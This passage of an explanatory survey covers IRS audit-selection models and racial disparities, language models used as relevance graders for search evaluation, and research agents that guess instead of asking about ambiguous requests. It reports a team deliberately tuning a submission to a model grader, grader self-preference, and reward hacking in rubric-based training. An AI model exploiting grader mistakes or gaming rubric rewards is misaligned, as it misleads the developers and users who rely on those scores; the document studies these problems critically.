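The gap reversed when the target was all unreported tax. The two targets lead auditors to different kinds of error. Among Black claimants, 26.6 percent had wrongly claimed a child or other dependent, compared with 16.3 percent of other claimants. Family structure probably contributes to this difference, because fewer Black parents are married, and the rules can prevent someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child from claiming that child.

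The largest amounts of unreported tax came mainly from business owners who had hidden so much income that they appeared poor enough for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). These owners were disproportionately non-Black. A model that counts only overclaimed credits gives them too little priority, because they also owe tax on the hidden income. In 2014 the EITC was worth at most $6,143, but the tax due on hidden income has no such limit.

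Both models predicted dollar amounts and differed only in whether they counted all underreporting or just overclaimed credits. When the researchers predicted the likelihood of an error above $100 instead, the racial gap grew for total underreporting but shrank for credit overclaims. The choice between likelihood and amount therefore doesn't explain the racial gap, though it mattered a lot for income.

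Imperfect predictions also widened the gap. It was 1.75 percentage points when a model predicted credit overclaims, but only 1.08 under a perfect ranking by the same target. The data that help establish whether a child qualifies were less complete for Black families. Birth records lacked information about the father for 54 percent of Black claimants' returns, compared with 37 percent of others. Even if the random audits correctly identified who had made an error, the model's predictions could still be less accurate for some groups.

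The simulation is strong circumstantial evidence about the actual audits, since a model with the same purpose and much the same data produced a gap close to the observed one. It can't establish how much each cause contributed, because the agency keeps its selection methods confidential.

Choosing EITC audits by money owed would also make the average audit more expensive. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent of the audits, which would raise the average cost from about $33 to $345. The average audit would find $10,164 instead of $5,952, so the additional tax would far exceed the additional cost. But the existing budget would pay for only about a tenth as many audits, and these might find less in total.

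### Why the IRS looked for errors in credits

The cost of audits is one reason for the agency's approach. The agency conducted 94 percent of its audits of 2014 EITC returns by mail. The average EITC audit takes up to five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, while returns from people with very high incomes are far more complex.

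The IRS also wants to avoid auditing people who owe nothing. An audit takes time and causes stress, and the agency often withholds a refund until the audit ends, which can leave a poor family unable to pay the rent. Predicting the likelihood of an error is a better way to avoid these audits than predicting the amount owed.

The usual measure of a selection method, the share of audits that change nothing, can make the method look better than it is. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, covers how the IRS chooses which returns claiming refundable credits to audit. GAO asked the IRS to calculate this share without "default" audits, which the taxpayer loses by not responding. Suppose 60 of 100 people never answer and lose the credit, and 20 of the 40 who answer prove their claims were correct. The IRS would report that 20 percent of its audits changed nothing, although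 half of the people who answered had done nothing wrong. Some of the other 60 may also have been entitled to the credit.

Another reason is that federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, which include wrongly paid credits. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that the improper payment rate for the EITC rose from 24 percent in 2020 to 32 percent in 2022. However, Elzayn and colleagues point out that this law effectively requires a minimum number of random audits, but doesn't dictate how many ordinary audits the IRS must conduct. Congress had not ordered the agency to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

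The pressure to audit Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claims was more political than legal. In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement so that House Republicans would preserve funding for the credit. More recently, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), official reports on improper payments led Congress and government watchdogs to push for more EITC audits, and this push influenced how the IRS set its algorithms.

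### The agency's response

The researchers first published their findings in January 2023. That May, Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was considering whether to look for broader tax problems instead of EITC overclaims. In September 2023, Werfel told Congress that internal work had confirmed the general findings. He promised substantially fewer mail audits of refundable credits and said the IRS had changed how its risk score used information about where children lived. He said the IRS would also test two other ways of selecting EITC returns, but not whether either would predict total underreporting.

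Conducting fewer EITC audits narrows the overall gap but does not necessarily make selection among claimants fairer. If the IRS had halved its audits of both groups in 2014, the audit rates would have been 1.50 percent for Black claimants and 0.52 percent for the other group. The difference would have shrunk by half, but Black claimants would still have been almost three times as likely to be audited.

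By May 2025, the IRS had reduced audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims and tested two new selection models, but it had no results yet, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The IRS agreed to check the demographics of its audit selections every year.

Meanwhile, the IRS was losing the people who could audit complicated returns. Just over a quarter of its revenue agents and tax examiners left in 2025, according to Sahadi (2026) in *What are your chances of being audited*. CBS News reports in *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* that the money collected through audits fell by $3.5 billion that fiscal year.

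In January 2026, ten senators complained that the IRS was auditing low-income EITC claimants at a higher rate than people earning $500,000 to $1 million, according to Fox Rothschild's *Group of U.S. Senators Sound Alarm About State of Federal Tax Enforcement* (2026). The agency says AI will help it choose better targets, and Barry Johnson, its former chief data officer, told Sahadi it would make the IRS more efficient at finding unpaid tax. But a better model does not remove the incentive to choose cheap audits. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* predicts that the agency will pursue easy targets such as refundable credits.

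Outsiders also have difficulty checking what the new systems do. In September 2026, the inspector general reported on five AI systems that help the IRS choose its cases. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS agreed to complete the assessments by November.

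### Errors, debts and fraud

None of these scores measures fraud, which requires intent in tax cases, as it did in Amsterdam's welfare cases. The labels in both studies record how much tax people failed to report, but not why.

A grandmother might claim the EITC for a grandchild who lived with her for five months, not knowing that the rules require more than half the year. An audit could cost her thousands of dollars, though she has not committed fraud. A café owner who deliberately leaves $2,000 of cash takings off his return has committed fraud, but he may owe only a few hundred dollars. A model that predicts the amount owed would rank the grandmother above him. A model that predicts the likelihood of error might do the same, because records of where a child lives can reveal her mistake, while there may be no record of his cash.

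The taxpayer with an 80 percent chance of owing $500 and the one with a 20 percent chance of owing $20,000 could each have lied or misunderstood a form. Sometimes a paid tax preparer is the one who lied, by inventing a deduction without the client's knowledge.

Large amounts of unreported business income may well be deliberate more often than incorrect claims about children, but neither study tested this. To train a model to find fraud, the IRS would need labels that record evidence of intent, such as forged receipts or a second set of accounts. Criminal convictions would be a poor substitute, because they cover only people whom investigators chose to pursue and prosecutors could convict. Honest mistakes may not require an audit. Werfel told Congress that the agency was working on early warnings about possible errors, so that people could correct their own returns.

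## Language models as judges of search results

The IRS pays examiners for its most reliable labels, and researchers who test search systems have traditionally paid people to judge which documents are relevant. Many researchers now use language models as graders instead, which costs far less. But a grader may be the same kind of model as the one that ranked the documents.

### How a search system gets its score

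To compare search systems, researchers give them all the same queries and score the results against one set of relevance judgments. Nobody can judge every document in a large collection, so the organisers of TREC, the conference that hosted the Legal Track, usually take a shortcut called pooling. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes how it works:

1. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for each query.
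2. The organisers combine the top documents from all the lists, for example the first 20 from each.
3. An assessor judges every document in this pool.
4. All other documents count as irrelevant.

A common score is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when documents with high grades are near the top. One version divides each document's grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides this total by the total for the best possible order. Suppose a query has only two relevant documents, with grades of 3 and 2, and a system puts them in first and third place. Its total is 3 + 2/2 = 4. The best order, with them in first and second place, would give about 4.26, so the system's nDCG is about 0.94. Researchers average this score over all the queries.

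### What UMBRELA asks a model to do

UMBRELA is a free program for grading search results with a language model. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, built it to reproduce a method that Microsoft had developed for its search engine Bing but had not released as software. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received a query, a passage and instructions to grade the passage on this scale:

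- 0: it has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query.
- 2: it has some answer, but the answer is unclear or buried in other material.
- 3: it is entirely about the query and contains the exact answer.

The instructions also told the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matched this, and how trustworthy the passage was. The model returned a single number without giving reasons.

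One query was about the daily life of Thai people, and one of the passages explained the colours of the Thai flag. A TREC assessor gave the passage a relevance score of 3, while UMBRELA gave it a 0. Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with UMBRELA, and their judgement seems right.

Other cases depend on what the searcher meant. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tried UMBRELA at a TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. One query was about how people should dispose of their electronic devices. UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage about recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the human assessor considered it irrelevant. The organisers had taken the queries from Bing's logs, so the assessor didn't know what the searcher had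 in mind either.

### Agreement on passages and agreement on rankings

A grader can disagree with people about many passages and still rank search systems much as they would. Researchers measure agreement on passages with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. They compare rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

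The table gives UMBRELA's agreement with TREC assessors. The figures for 2019 to 2023 come from regrading old experiments, and those for 2024 come from the trial.

| What the researchers compared | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grades of single passages, 2019–2023 | kappa | 0.31–0.37 |
| Single passages, relevant or not, 2019–2023 | kappa | 0.42–0.50 |
| Ranking of systems, 2019–2023 | tau | 0.87–0.94 |
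| Ranking of systems over 27 queries, 2024 | tau | 0.89 |
| Ranking of systems on one query, on average, 2024 | tau | 0.55 |

The 2024 trial compared 77 sets of results from 19 teams. UMBRELA and the assessors often ranked the sets differently on a single query, but many of these differences cancelled out in the average over 27 queries. With only nine queries, tau fell to 0.77 on average. Disagreements among human assessors also tend to have little effect on rankings.

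UMBRELA also gave higher grades than the assessors did. In the trial, it gave a grade of 2 or 3 to about 110 passages for an average query, while the assessors gave these grades to 84. This matters less for ranking search systems against each other than for deciding whether a particular passage is relevant.

The trial can't show whether UMBRELA disagreed with the assessors more than another person would have, because the organisers did not have the time or money for a second assessor to judge the same queries.

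### The case for model graders

Human judgments are expensive. According to Soboroff of NIST, which runs TREC, a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks. In the 2024 trial, assessors judged 27 queries in the usual way, while UMBRELA graded all 301. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace human ones for ranking systems in experiments of this kind.

The researchers also tried two ways of dividing the work. In one, assessors judged only passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, and in the other, they could also see and correct its grades. Skipping the rejected passages reduced the number to judge by about 40 percent. The researchers saw no obvious benefit over using UMBRELA alone, but the comparison was rough because each method covered different queries.

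Microsoft made a stronger claim for its own grader. Soboroff quotes its researchers as saying that the labels were "more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff", as well as faster and many times cheaper to produce. But Microsoft also had kinds of evidence that were missing from the TREC trial. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that the company chose the grader's instructions by comparing its labels with feedback from real searchers. It also regularly checked the labels against trained assessors' work.

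A third argument is consistency, since a model doesn't get tired and its criteria don't drift over weeks of work as a person's might. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese, suggests that a model grader may provide a stable baseline when researchers can afford only one human annotator. But it also found that graders were too generous, and that their grades were suitable for comparing systems by nDCG but not by precision or recall in the first ten results. Graders are not perfectly consistent, however. Balog and colleagues report that when a model grades several documents in one batch, the earlier documents can affect the grades of later ones.

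Cheap model judgments also add little if the model often makes mistakes. *The RAT* (2026) added 5,000 model-graded examples to 200 that people had judged. This narrowed the range of uncertainty for one success rate only from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points, because the model accepted too many bad results. The grader was GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, so a better one would probably have helped more.

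### Soboroff's argument about the answer key

Soboroff's main objection is that judging relevance and searching are the same task. If a model could judge relevance well, developers would use it to search. When researchers use its judgments as the answer key, they measure how closely each system agrees with the model. A system therefore loses points when it finds a relevant document that the model rejected.

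In an experiment published in 2001, he chose documents at random from the pool, treated them as relevant, and scored the systems again, which made the best systems look like the worst. Other researchers later explained that the random choice had favoured documents that many systems found, while the best systems had found relevant documents that the others missed.

Soboroff also offers a proof that no system can score higher than the answer key itself. This limit applies to human judgments too, but he considers people the right standard because search systems exist to serve them. The proof doesn't show that a grader will rank a better system below a worse one, since both may score well below the maximum. He also predicts that each new model will score worse than the old one. That could happen if the old model had supplied the answer key, but it doesn't follow from the proof alone.

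*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an earlier paper that also warned against replacing human assessors, offers two replies. A grader may be too expensive to use for searching, or it may have more information than the systems it grades. The paper concedes that the first reply fails if a system uses the grader only to reorder a few documents at the end of a search. Soboroff accepts a version of the second, since a model trained on human judgments for the test queries would have information that the search systems lack. He would also consider using models to look for assessors' mistakes or to produce rough training data.

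### Clarke and Dietz's experiments

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, challenged the conclusions of the 2024 trial using its own data. They argued that a few very poor systems, which are easy to tell apart from the rest, had helped to raise tau to 0.89. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA's judgments and the assessors' put 24 percent of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. A researcher who wants to show that a new method beats the best existing ones needs agreement among these top systems. Clarke and Dietz acknowledged that some of the disagreement could be chance, because the assessors had judged only 27 queries.

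One team deliberately designed its submission to the track to score well with a model grader. The submission ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the assessors' grades. Keeping UMBRELA's grades secret would not have prevented this, because the team did not need them.

The team also used a model's judgments in a more ordinary way, to reorder a standard system's results. This raised the system from 9th to 4th place in the assessors' ranking and from 7th to 3rd in UMBRELA's. A grader can therefore improve a search system, which gives honest developers a reason to build one into their products.

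Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if everyone did so. They reordered every submission by UMBRELA's grades and then compared UMBRELA's ranking of the systems with the assessors' ranking:

| Systems compared | Tau for the original results | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the best five systems after reordering, tau was −0.40, so UMBRELA and the assessors ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. Twelve systems scored an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'.

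The assessors' scores also rose, though much less than UMBRELA's, so reordering helped searchers. But it made UMBRELA less useful as a test. Tau may have fallen partly because the systems became more alike, which makes any ranking less certain. The simulation was also an extreme case, since it used the same grades to reorder the results and to score them.

### Bias towards similar rankers

Balog and colleagues tested whether language models used as graders favour search systems that also use a language model to rank results. They used TREC data from 2019 and 2020, along with artificial rankings whose quality they could control. The graders were significantly biased towards rankings by language models. They were also more lenient than people and had difficulty detecting small but real differences between systems. A preliminary test found no evidence that they treated AI-written text differently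 from other text.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found a similar bias among re-rankers, models that reorder an initial list of results. When researchers used these models as graders, each rated its own ranking highest, followed by rankings from models in the same family. Models that do not reason step by step sometimes also favoured other such models.

This can happen even when the grader does not recognise output from its own model family. If two models both overvalue passages that repeat the words of the query, one will rank those passages highly and the other will give them high grades.

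### Goodhart's law

Clarke and Dietz expect graders to agree less with people as developers build graders into their systems. They cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The grader's score may have reflected quality only because developers were not specifically trying to raise it. Once they are, they can raise it by exploiting the grader's mistakes as well as by improving their systems.

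Suppose the investors' lawyer is looking for emails about backdated sales, and a developer tests the search software with a model grader. The lawyer would give some of the emails different grades:

| Email | Grader | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| A manager asks for an earlier date on a contract | 3 | 3 |
| An auditor asks why a sale came before the delivery | 2 | 2 |
| A notice to all staff explains the rules on backdating | 3 | 0 |
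| A manager replies, "The usual arrangement for Lantern" | 0 | 3 |
| An invitation to lunch | 0 | 0 |
| A notice about parking | 0 | 0 |

The developer tries four versions of the software, each of which returns three emails. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score is the sum of their grades:

| Version | Emails returned | Grader's score | Lawyer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract, lunch, parking | 3 | 3 |
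| 2 | Contract, auditor, lunch | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Contract, staff notice, auditor | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | Contract, auditor, Lantern | 5 | 8 |

The grader's score is a good guide between versions 1 and 2, because both scores rise by two points. The developer then produces version 3 by reordering the emails by the grader's grades. The grader's score rises to 8, but the only change for the lawyer is that a useless notice has replaced a lunch invitation. If the developer later tries version 4, which is the version the lawyer needs, he will reject it because the grader's score falls.

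The mistake can become permanent if the developer also uses the grader's labels to train the software:

1. A language model ranks the emails.
2. A grader from the same family scores the ranking and labels the emails.
3. The developer trains the next ranking model on those labels, which include the staff notice as a relevant email and the Lantern reply as an irrelevant one.
4. The same grader tests the new model and gives it a higher score for having learned this.

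This cycle doesn't require anyone to cheat, and every score in the developer's records will improve. Balog and colleagues compare such biases to reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. Clarke and Dietz simulated reordering but not repeated training, so their figures don't show how quickly this cycle would make a search system worse.

### Which problems better models solve

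In 2025, the TREC track again used both people and models to grade results (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). It combined several newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The requests were now several sentences long, and each passage received a grade from 0 to 4 based on how many parts of the request it answered. Human assessors judged results for 22 of the 105 requests.

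In the published scores, people and models agreed more closely about the best systems than in 2024. They ranked the same system first and put the same ten systems in the top ten. Among the top 20, they disagreed about the order of 18 of the 190 pairs, or about 9 percent, compared with 24 percent the year before. But within the top ten, they disagreed about 11 of the 45 pairs, or 24 percent. The task and the score also changed, so better models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

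Agreement also varies with the task. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a tau of 0.68 for a grader in a 2025 experiment on helping readers judge whether news is trustworthy.

Agreement on single passages remained low. TREC also invited teams to submit automatic relevance judgments, and the best of the 36 submissions matched the assessors' grade for only 34 percent of passages, with a kappa of 0.21. The organisers' submission, which used GPT-5, matched 29 percent, with a kappa of 0.10. Another submission matched 32 percent but had a kappa of zero, so its agreement was no better than chance. These kappas are not directly comparable with UMBRELA's earlier ones because the scale was different, but *TRUE* (2025) also found kappas of only about 0.20 to 0.45 on older collections.

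The 2025 organisers also had an OpenAI model check whether the cited passages supported the systems' answers, and it still gave nearly every system a higher score than the assessors did.

Better models should misread fewer passages, and they may become better at telling similar systems apart. But they do not remove the circularity of a model grading results it helped to rank. A better grader is also a better ranker, so developers will have more reason to build it into their search systems. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight language models on medical questions and found that all eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The study covered written answers, not search results, but it suggests that newer models still favour their own work.

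Using a grader from a different model family helps, and *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) does this to guard against circular judgments. But *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* found biases between families, which suggests that this isn't a complete solution. Models from different companies can share a mistake, and then the second model will confirm it.

A better model also cannot determine from a short query whether the searcher counted batteries as electronic devices. A hired assessor would have the same difficulty, so replacing the grader with just any person would not help. The searcher could answer in a few seconds, and the investors' lawyer could correct the grades for the staff notice and the Lantern reply just as easily.

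Developers could therefore use a model grader for everyday comparisons and have people judge new queries from time to time, without using those judgments to adjust the system. Upadhyay and colleagues thought that about ten queries could give a reasonable ranking in the 2024 trial. That would be enough to show that a submission belongs in 28th place instead of 5th, but developers would need many more queries to choose between two nearly equal systems.

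## Research agents given an incomplete request

Research agents are language models that search the web many times, read what they find and write a report. Unlike a search engine, they can ask the user to clarify a request, such as whether a question about electronic devices also covers batteries. But when a request could mean several things, they usually guess which one the user wants, and a report based on a wrong guess can be just as well cited.

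### How one request becomes many searches

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, describe a common design in which language models play several roles:

1. A planner turns the request into a research brief.
2. A supervisor divides the brief into sub-questions and assigns them to researchers.
3. The researchers write search queries, choose which results to read and summarise what they find.
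4. The supervisor checks progress and assigns more work until the brief seems covered or the agent reaches a limit.
5. A reporter combines the summaries into one long report.

Suppose a buyer at a manufacturing company tells such an agent to "find out whether this supplier has committed fraud". The planner could interpret this request in at least three ways. The findings in the last row are for an invented supplier.

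| | Convictions | Allegations | Suspicious accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-question | Has a court convicted the company or its directors? | Has anyone accused them of fraud? | Do the company's figures make sense? |
| Search terms | "convicted", "sentenced" | "lawsuit", "whistleblower" | "annual accounts", "auditor resigns" |
| Sources | Court records, prosecutors' announcements | News, pending lawsuits | Company filings, ownership registers |
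| When to stop | After checking the courts where the company operates | When searches turn up only known accusations | After explaining or listing every oddity |
| Finding | No convictions | A former manager alleges false invoices | A fifth of sales went to a firm that the director's brother owns |

All three reports could be accurate. But if the planner chooses convictions, the agent may report that there is no evidence of fraud, with a working link to every court register, and the buyer may sign the contract. She could not tell from the citations that the agent never looked at the accounts.

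The later steps are unlikely to correct the planner's choice, because a researcher who searches court records has little chance of coming across the brother's firm. Agents can also get stuck on a guess they make during the search. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) calls this "premature branch commitment" and gives the example of a search for a ramen shop near Tokyo station that has a red lantern outside. An agent might first try a famous chain. If the chain doesn't fit the clues, a good agent goes back to them, while a poor one keeps searching for the chain. In the cases where GPT-5.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.7, the paper reports that Claude often kept pursuing a guess that didn't fit the clues.

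Rewriting the report may not help much either. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' drafts with their final reports and found that recommendations often kept the same general direction despite substantial rewriting.

### When a question is worth asking

The agent could ask the buyer what she means by fraud. Suppose it estimates a 50 percent chance that she cares about the accounts, 30 percent for allegations and 20 percent for convictions. A report on what she wants is worth $1,000 to her, and a report on something else is worth $200.

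- If the agent guesses that she means the accounts, the expected value is 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $200 = $600.
- If it asks and she answers, the value is $1,000 minus the cost of the question.

The agent should therefore ask if the question costs her less than $400 in time, annoyance and delay. More generally, a question is worth at most

chance that the guess is wrong × loss from a wrong guess × chance that the user can answer.

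| Situation | Chance of a wrong guess | Loss | Chance of a useful answer | Question worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 50% | $800 | 100% | $400 |
| Her earlier messages were about the accounts | 5% | $800 | 100% | $40 |
| She probably doesn't know what she wants | 50% | $800 | 25% | $100 |
| So few records exist that every reading leads to the same work | 50% | $20 | 100% | $10 |

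The loss also depends on whether she would notice a wrong guess. If she noticed immediately and could run the agent again for $30, asking her first would save little more than that. If she didn't notice and signed a contract with a fraudulent supplier, she could lose far more than $800.

An agent can make this comparison only if it recognises that the request has more than one reading. Most of the experiments test whether agents recognise this.

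### InteractComp

Researchers were studying clarifying questions before language models could carry out long searches on their own. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, collected more than 10,000 questions and answers about what people might mean by a search topic. They found that one good question could improve the precision of the top search result by more than 150 percent, though that figure comes from an idealised model that always chose the best question, not a real system.

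Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, tested whether agents would ask when they needed to. They wrote 210 questions in English and Chinese as follows:

1. They paired an obscure answer with something popular that resembles it, such as the Swiss team sport Hornussen with baseball.
2. They wrote a question using only what the two have in common. Both are team sports in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it.
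3. They put the distinguishing details, such as Hornussen's plastic puck and the defenders' wooden boards, in a separate text that only a simulated user could see.
4. They rewrote any question that two or more of three language models could answer without asking the user.

Agents had ten rounds, and in each they could search, ask the user a question or give a final answer. GPT-4o played the user and could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the 17 models. The researchers also tested it under other conditions:

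| What GPT-5 could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 7.6% |
| Search | 9.5% |
| Questions to the user | 25.2% |
| Search and questions | 13.7% |
| The missing details, supplied in full | 67.9% |

Another OpenAI model, o3, rose from 10.0 percent with search and questions to 71.5 percent with the missing details.

GPT-5 did better when it could only ask than when it could also search, perhaps because it searched when it should have asked. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question if told to check, but that this ability rarely affects how they answer. Giving them retrieved text made them even less likely to ask.

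Deng and colleagues then required agents to ask a minimum number of questions, apparently on 50 of the 210 items. When GPT-5 could choose how many questions to ask, within a limit of 20 rounds, it asked only about two on average and answered 20 percent of the items correctly. When it had to ask at least eight, it answered 40 percent correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 18 percent, and GPT-4o mini did not improve, although it asked far more questions than before. In one failed attempt at the Hornussen question, an agent asked four questions, all about features of hockey, then answered "Ice Hockey" with 75 percent confidence.

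Deng and colleagues blame the low scores mainly on overconfidence. That fits GPT-5, which usually failed because it answered after asking little or nothing. But even when it had to ask, it did much worse than when it was given the missing details, so it also had trouble choosing the right questions. The rules made this harder. Agents were instructed not to ask the user to confirm a complete answer, so they had to think of the puck before they could ask about it. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 13.7 to 25.7 percent when the simulated user could reply in full sentences.

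InteractComp also uses questions designed to be unanswerable without help, whereas someone trying to identify Hornussen would probably mention the puck. Its results therefore show that these models often failed to ask when they needed to, but they don't measure how often ordinary requests require a question.

### Tests of newer agents

In a long search, an agent may not need to ask the user a question until partway through. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench to test this. It has 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with one to three ambiguities each. For example, a description may fit several people, or a ranking may depend on which standard the user has in mind. A simulated user gives the agent a clue if it asks about the right ambiguity.

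ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest accuracy, 43.1 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 40.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 with 39.8 percent. Gemini reached 81 percent on versions of the questions without the ambiguities. Average accuracy across ten models rose from 28.6 to 33.7 percent with a reminder that requests might be ambiguous, but Claude's fell slightly.

Agents that searched and then asked got past 93.4 percent of the ambiguous steps. Those that guessed after little searching got past 56.5 percent, and those that searched repeatedly and then guessed got past 51.9 percent. The extra searching may not have caused the lower rate, because the agents chose when to search more and may have done so on the harder steps. But the agents that kept searching had often found several candidates already, and they could not learn from more searching which one the user meant.

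Agents were often better at noticing a factual mistake in a request than at noticing that it left a standard unstated. Search results conflict with a factual mistake but not with the buyer's request for evidence of fraud, so an agent that looks only for convictions will find plenty of court records and no sign that it has misunderstood her.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what real users leave out by asking three junior researchers to use a research agent for two weeks and revise their requests until the answers satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request contained information missing from the first. Users had most often left out the scope, such as a time or place, but in many cases they had lacked the technical term or hadn't said what kind of answer they wanted.

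The researchers then removed such details from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents. A model grader scored every report on how well it met the original request. For one set of questions, the results with all the removable details missing were:

| Agent | Score, full request | Score, vague request | Vague requests where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
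| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61.0% | 21.5% | 18.1% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0% | 33.4% | 1.2% |

Some of this loss was unavoidable, since no agent could tell which fungus the user meant from the words "a fungus". A person who really had typed the vague version might have been happy with a broader answer. In some cases the missing detail made no difference. A report on how methotrexate treats eczema still received a perfect score when the request left out the words "moderate-to-severe".

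Citations did not get significantly worse when requests were vague. On two other sets of questions, 71 percent of the documents GPT-5.4 cited supported its claims when the request was full, and 69 percent did when it was vague. In one example, DR Tulu received a question about using inhaled tranexamic acid to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 83 to 42 percent. A doctor could check every citation in that report, find them all sound, and still have the wrong advice for her patient.

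Research agents can write better reports when they ask the user about an incomplete request. Feng and colleagues shortened 100 detailed research requests and let agents put up to five rounds of questions to a simulated user. Reports improved in 74.4 percent of cases and got worse in 19.9 percent. The average score rose by 6.39 points out of 100, and all seven models, which dated from 2025, made gains. These results probably overstate the benefit, because the simulated user based its replies on a finished report, and the researchers scored each agent's report by how closely it matched that same one.

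Scores based only on the outcome can also give agents credit for lucky guesses. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 78 successful attempts by four models to choose the right item on a website after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the model chose while at least two items still fitted the request.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in these tests, with seven other models on simulated customer service tasks. On the telecoms tasks, asking an average of 1.6 questions improved Astra's score by 31.9 points, whereas GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained only 5.5 points. This suggests that newer models can be much better at choosing questions, although only Grok 4.6 showed a similar advantage.

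Zhang and colleagues also ran five of the models, including Astra, on research questions with some clues removed. Even when they could ask unlimited questions, the models averaged only 32.7 percent. The simulated user held between 2 and 20 clues and gave one per question, so a single well-chosen question was rarely enough.

### How training can discourage questions

Developers train many research agents by having them write several reports for the same request, scoring each one, and making the choices behind the better reports more likely. Simple right-or-wrong scoring doesn't work well for long reports. *DR Tulu*, the 2025 paper on the agent of that name, instead uses a rubric for each question, which is a list of weighted criteria. A language model scores the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

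*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) calculates the weighted average of these scores and adds smaller rewards for format, good citations and sufficient searching. Suppose the criterion "examines the accounts" has a weight of 3 and "names the directors" a weight of 1. A report that fully meets the first and half meets the second scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 4, or about 0.88.

None of these rewards is for asking the user a question. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the buyer's request. Three guess what she means and score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The fourth asks her and scores 0 because it contains no report. The average is about 0.38, so training makes the lucky guess more likely and the question less likely. Training on fully stated requests doesn't teach the agent to ask either, because it gains nothing by asking.

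This may explain why DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, both trained specifically for research, asked so much less often than GPT-5.4. But the models also differ in size and in other parts of their training, and Wen and colleagues did not test what caused the difference.

A rubric can also contain a misreading of the request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model write the criteria from a question and a reference answer, and mark each as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. If the reference answer covers only convictions, the model may make court records essential and leave out the accounts. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model research the question before writing the criteria, and reports competitive results from only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples. Such research might show that the supplier's auditor had resigned, but not whether the buyer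 cares about that.

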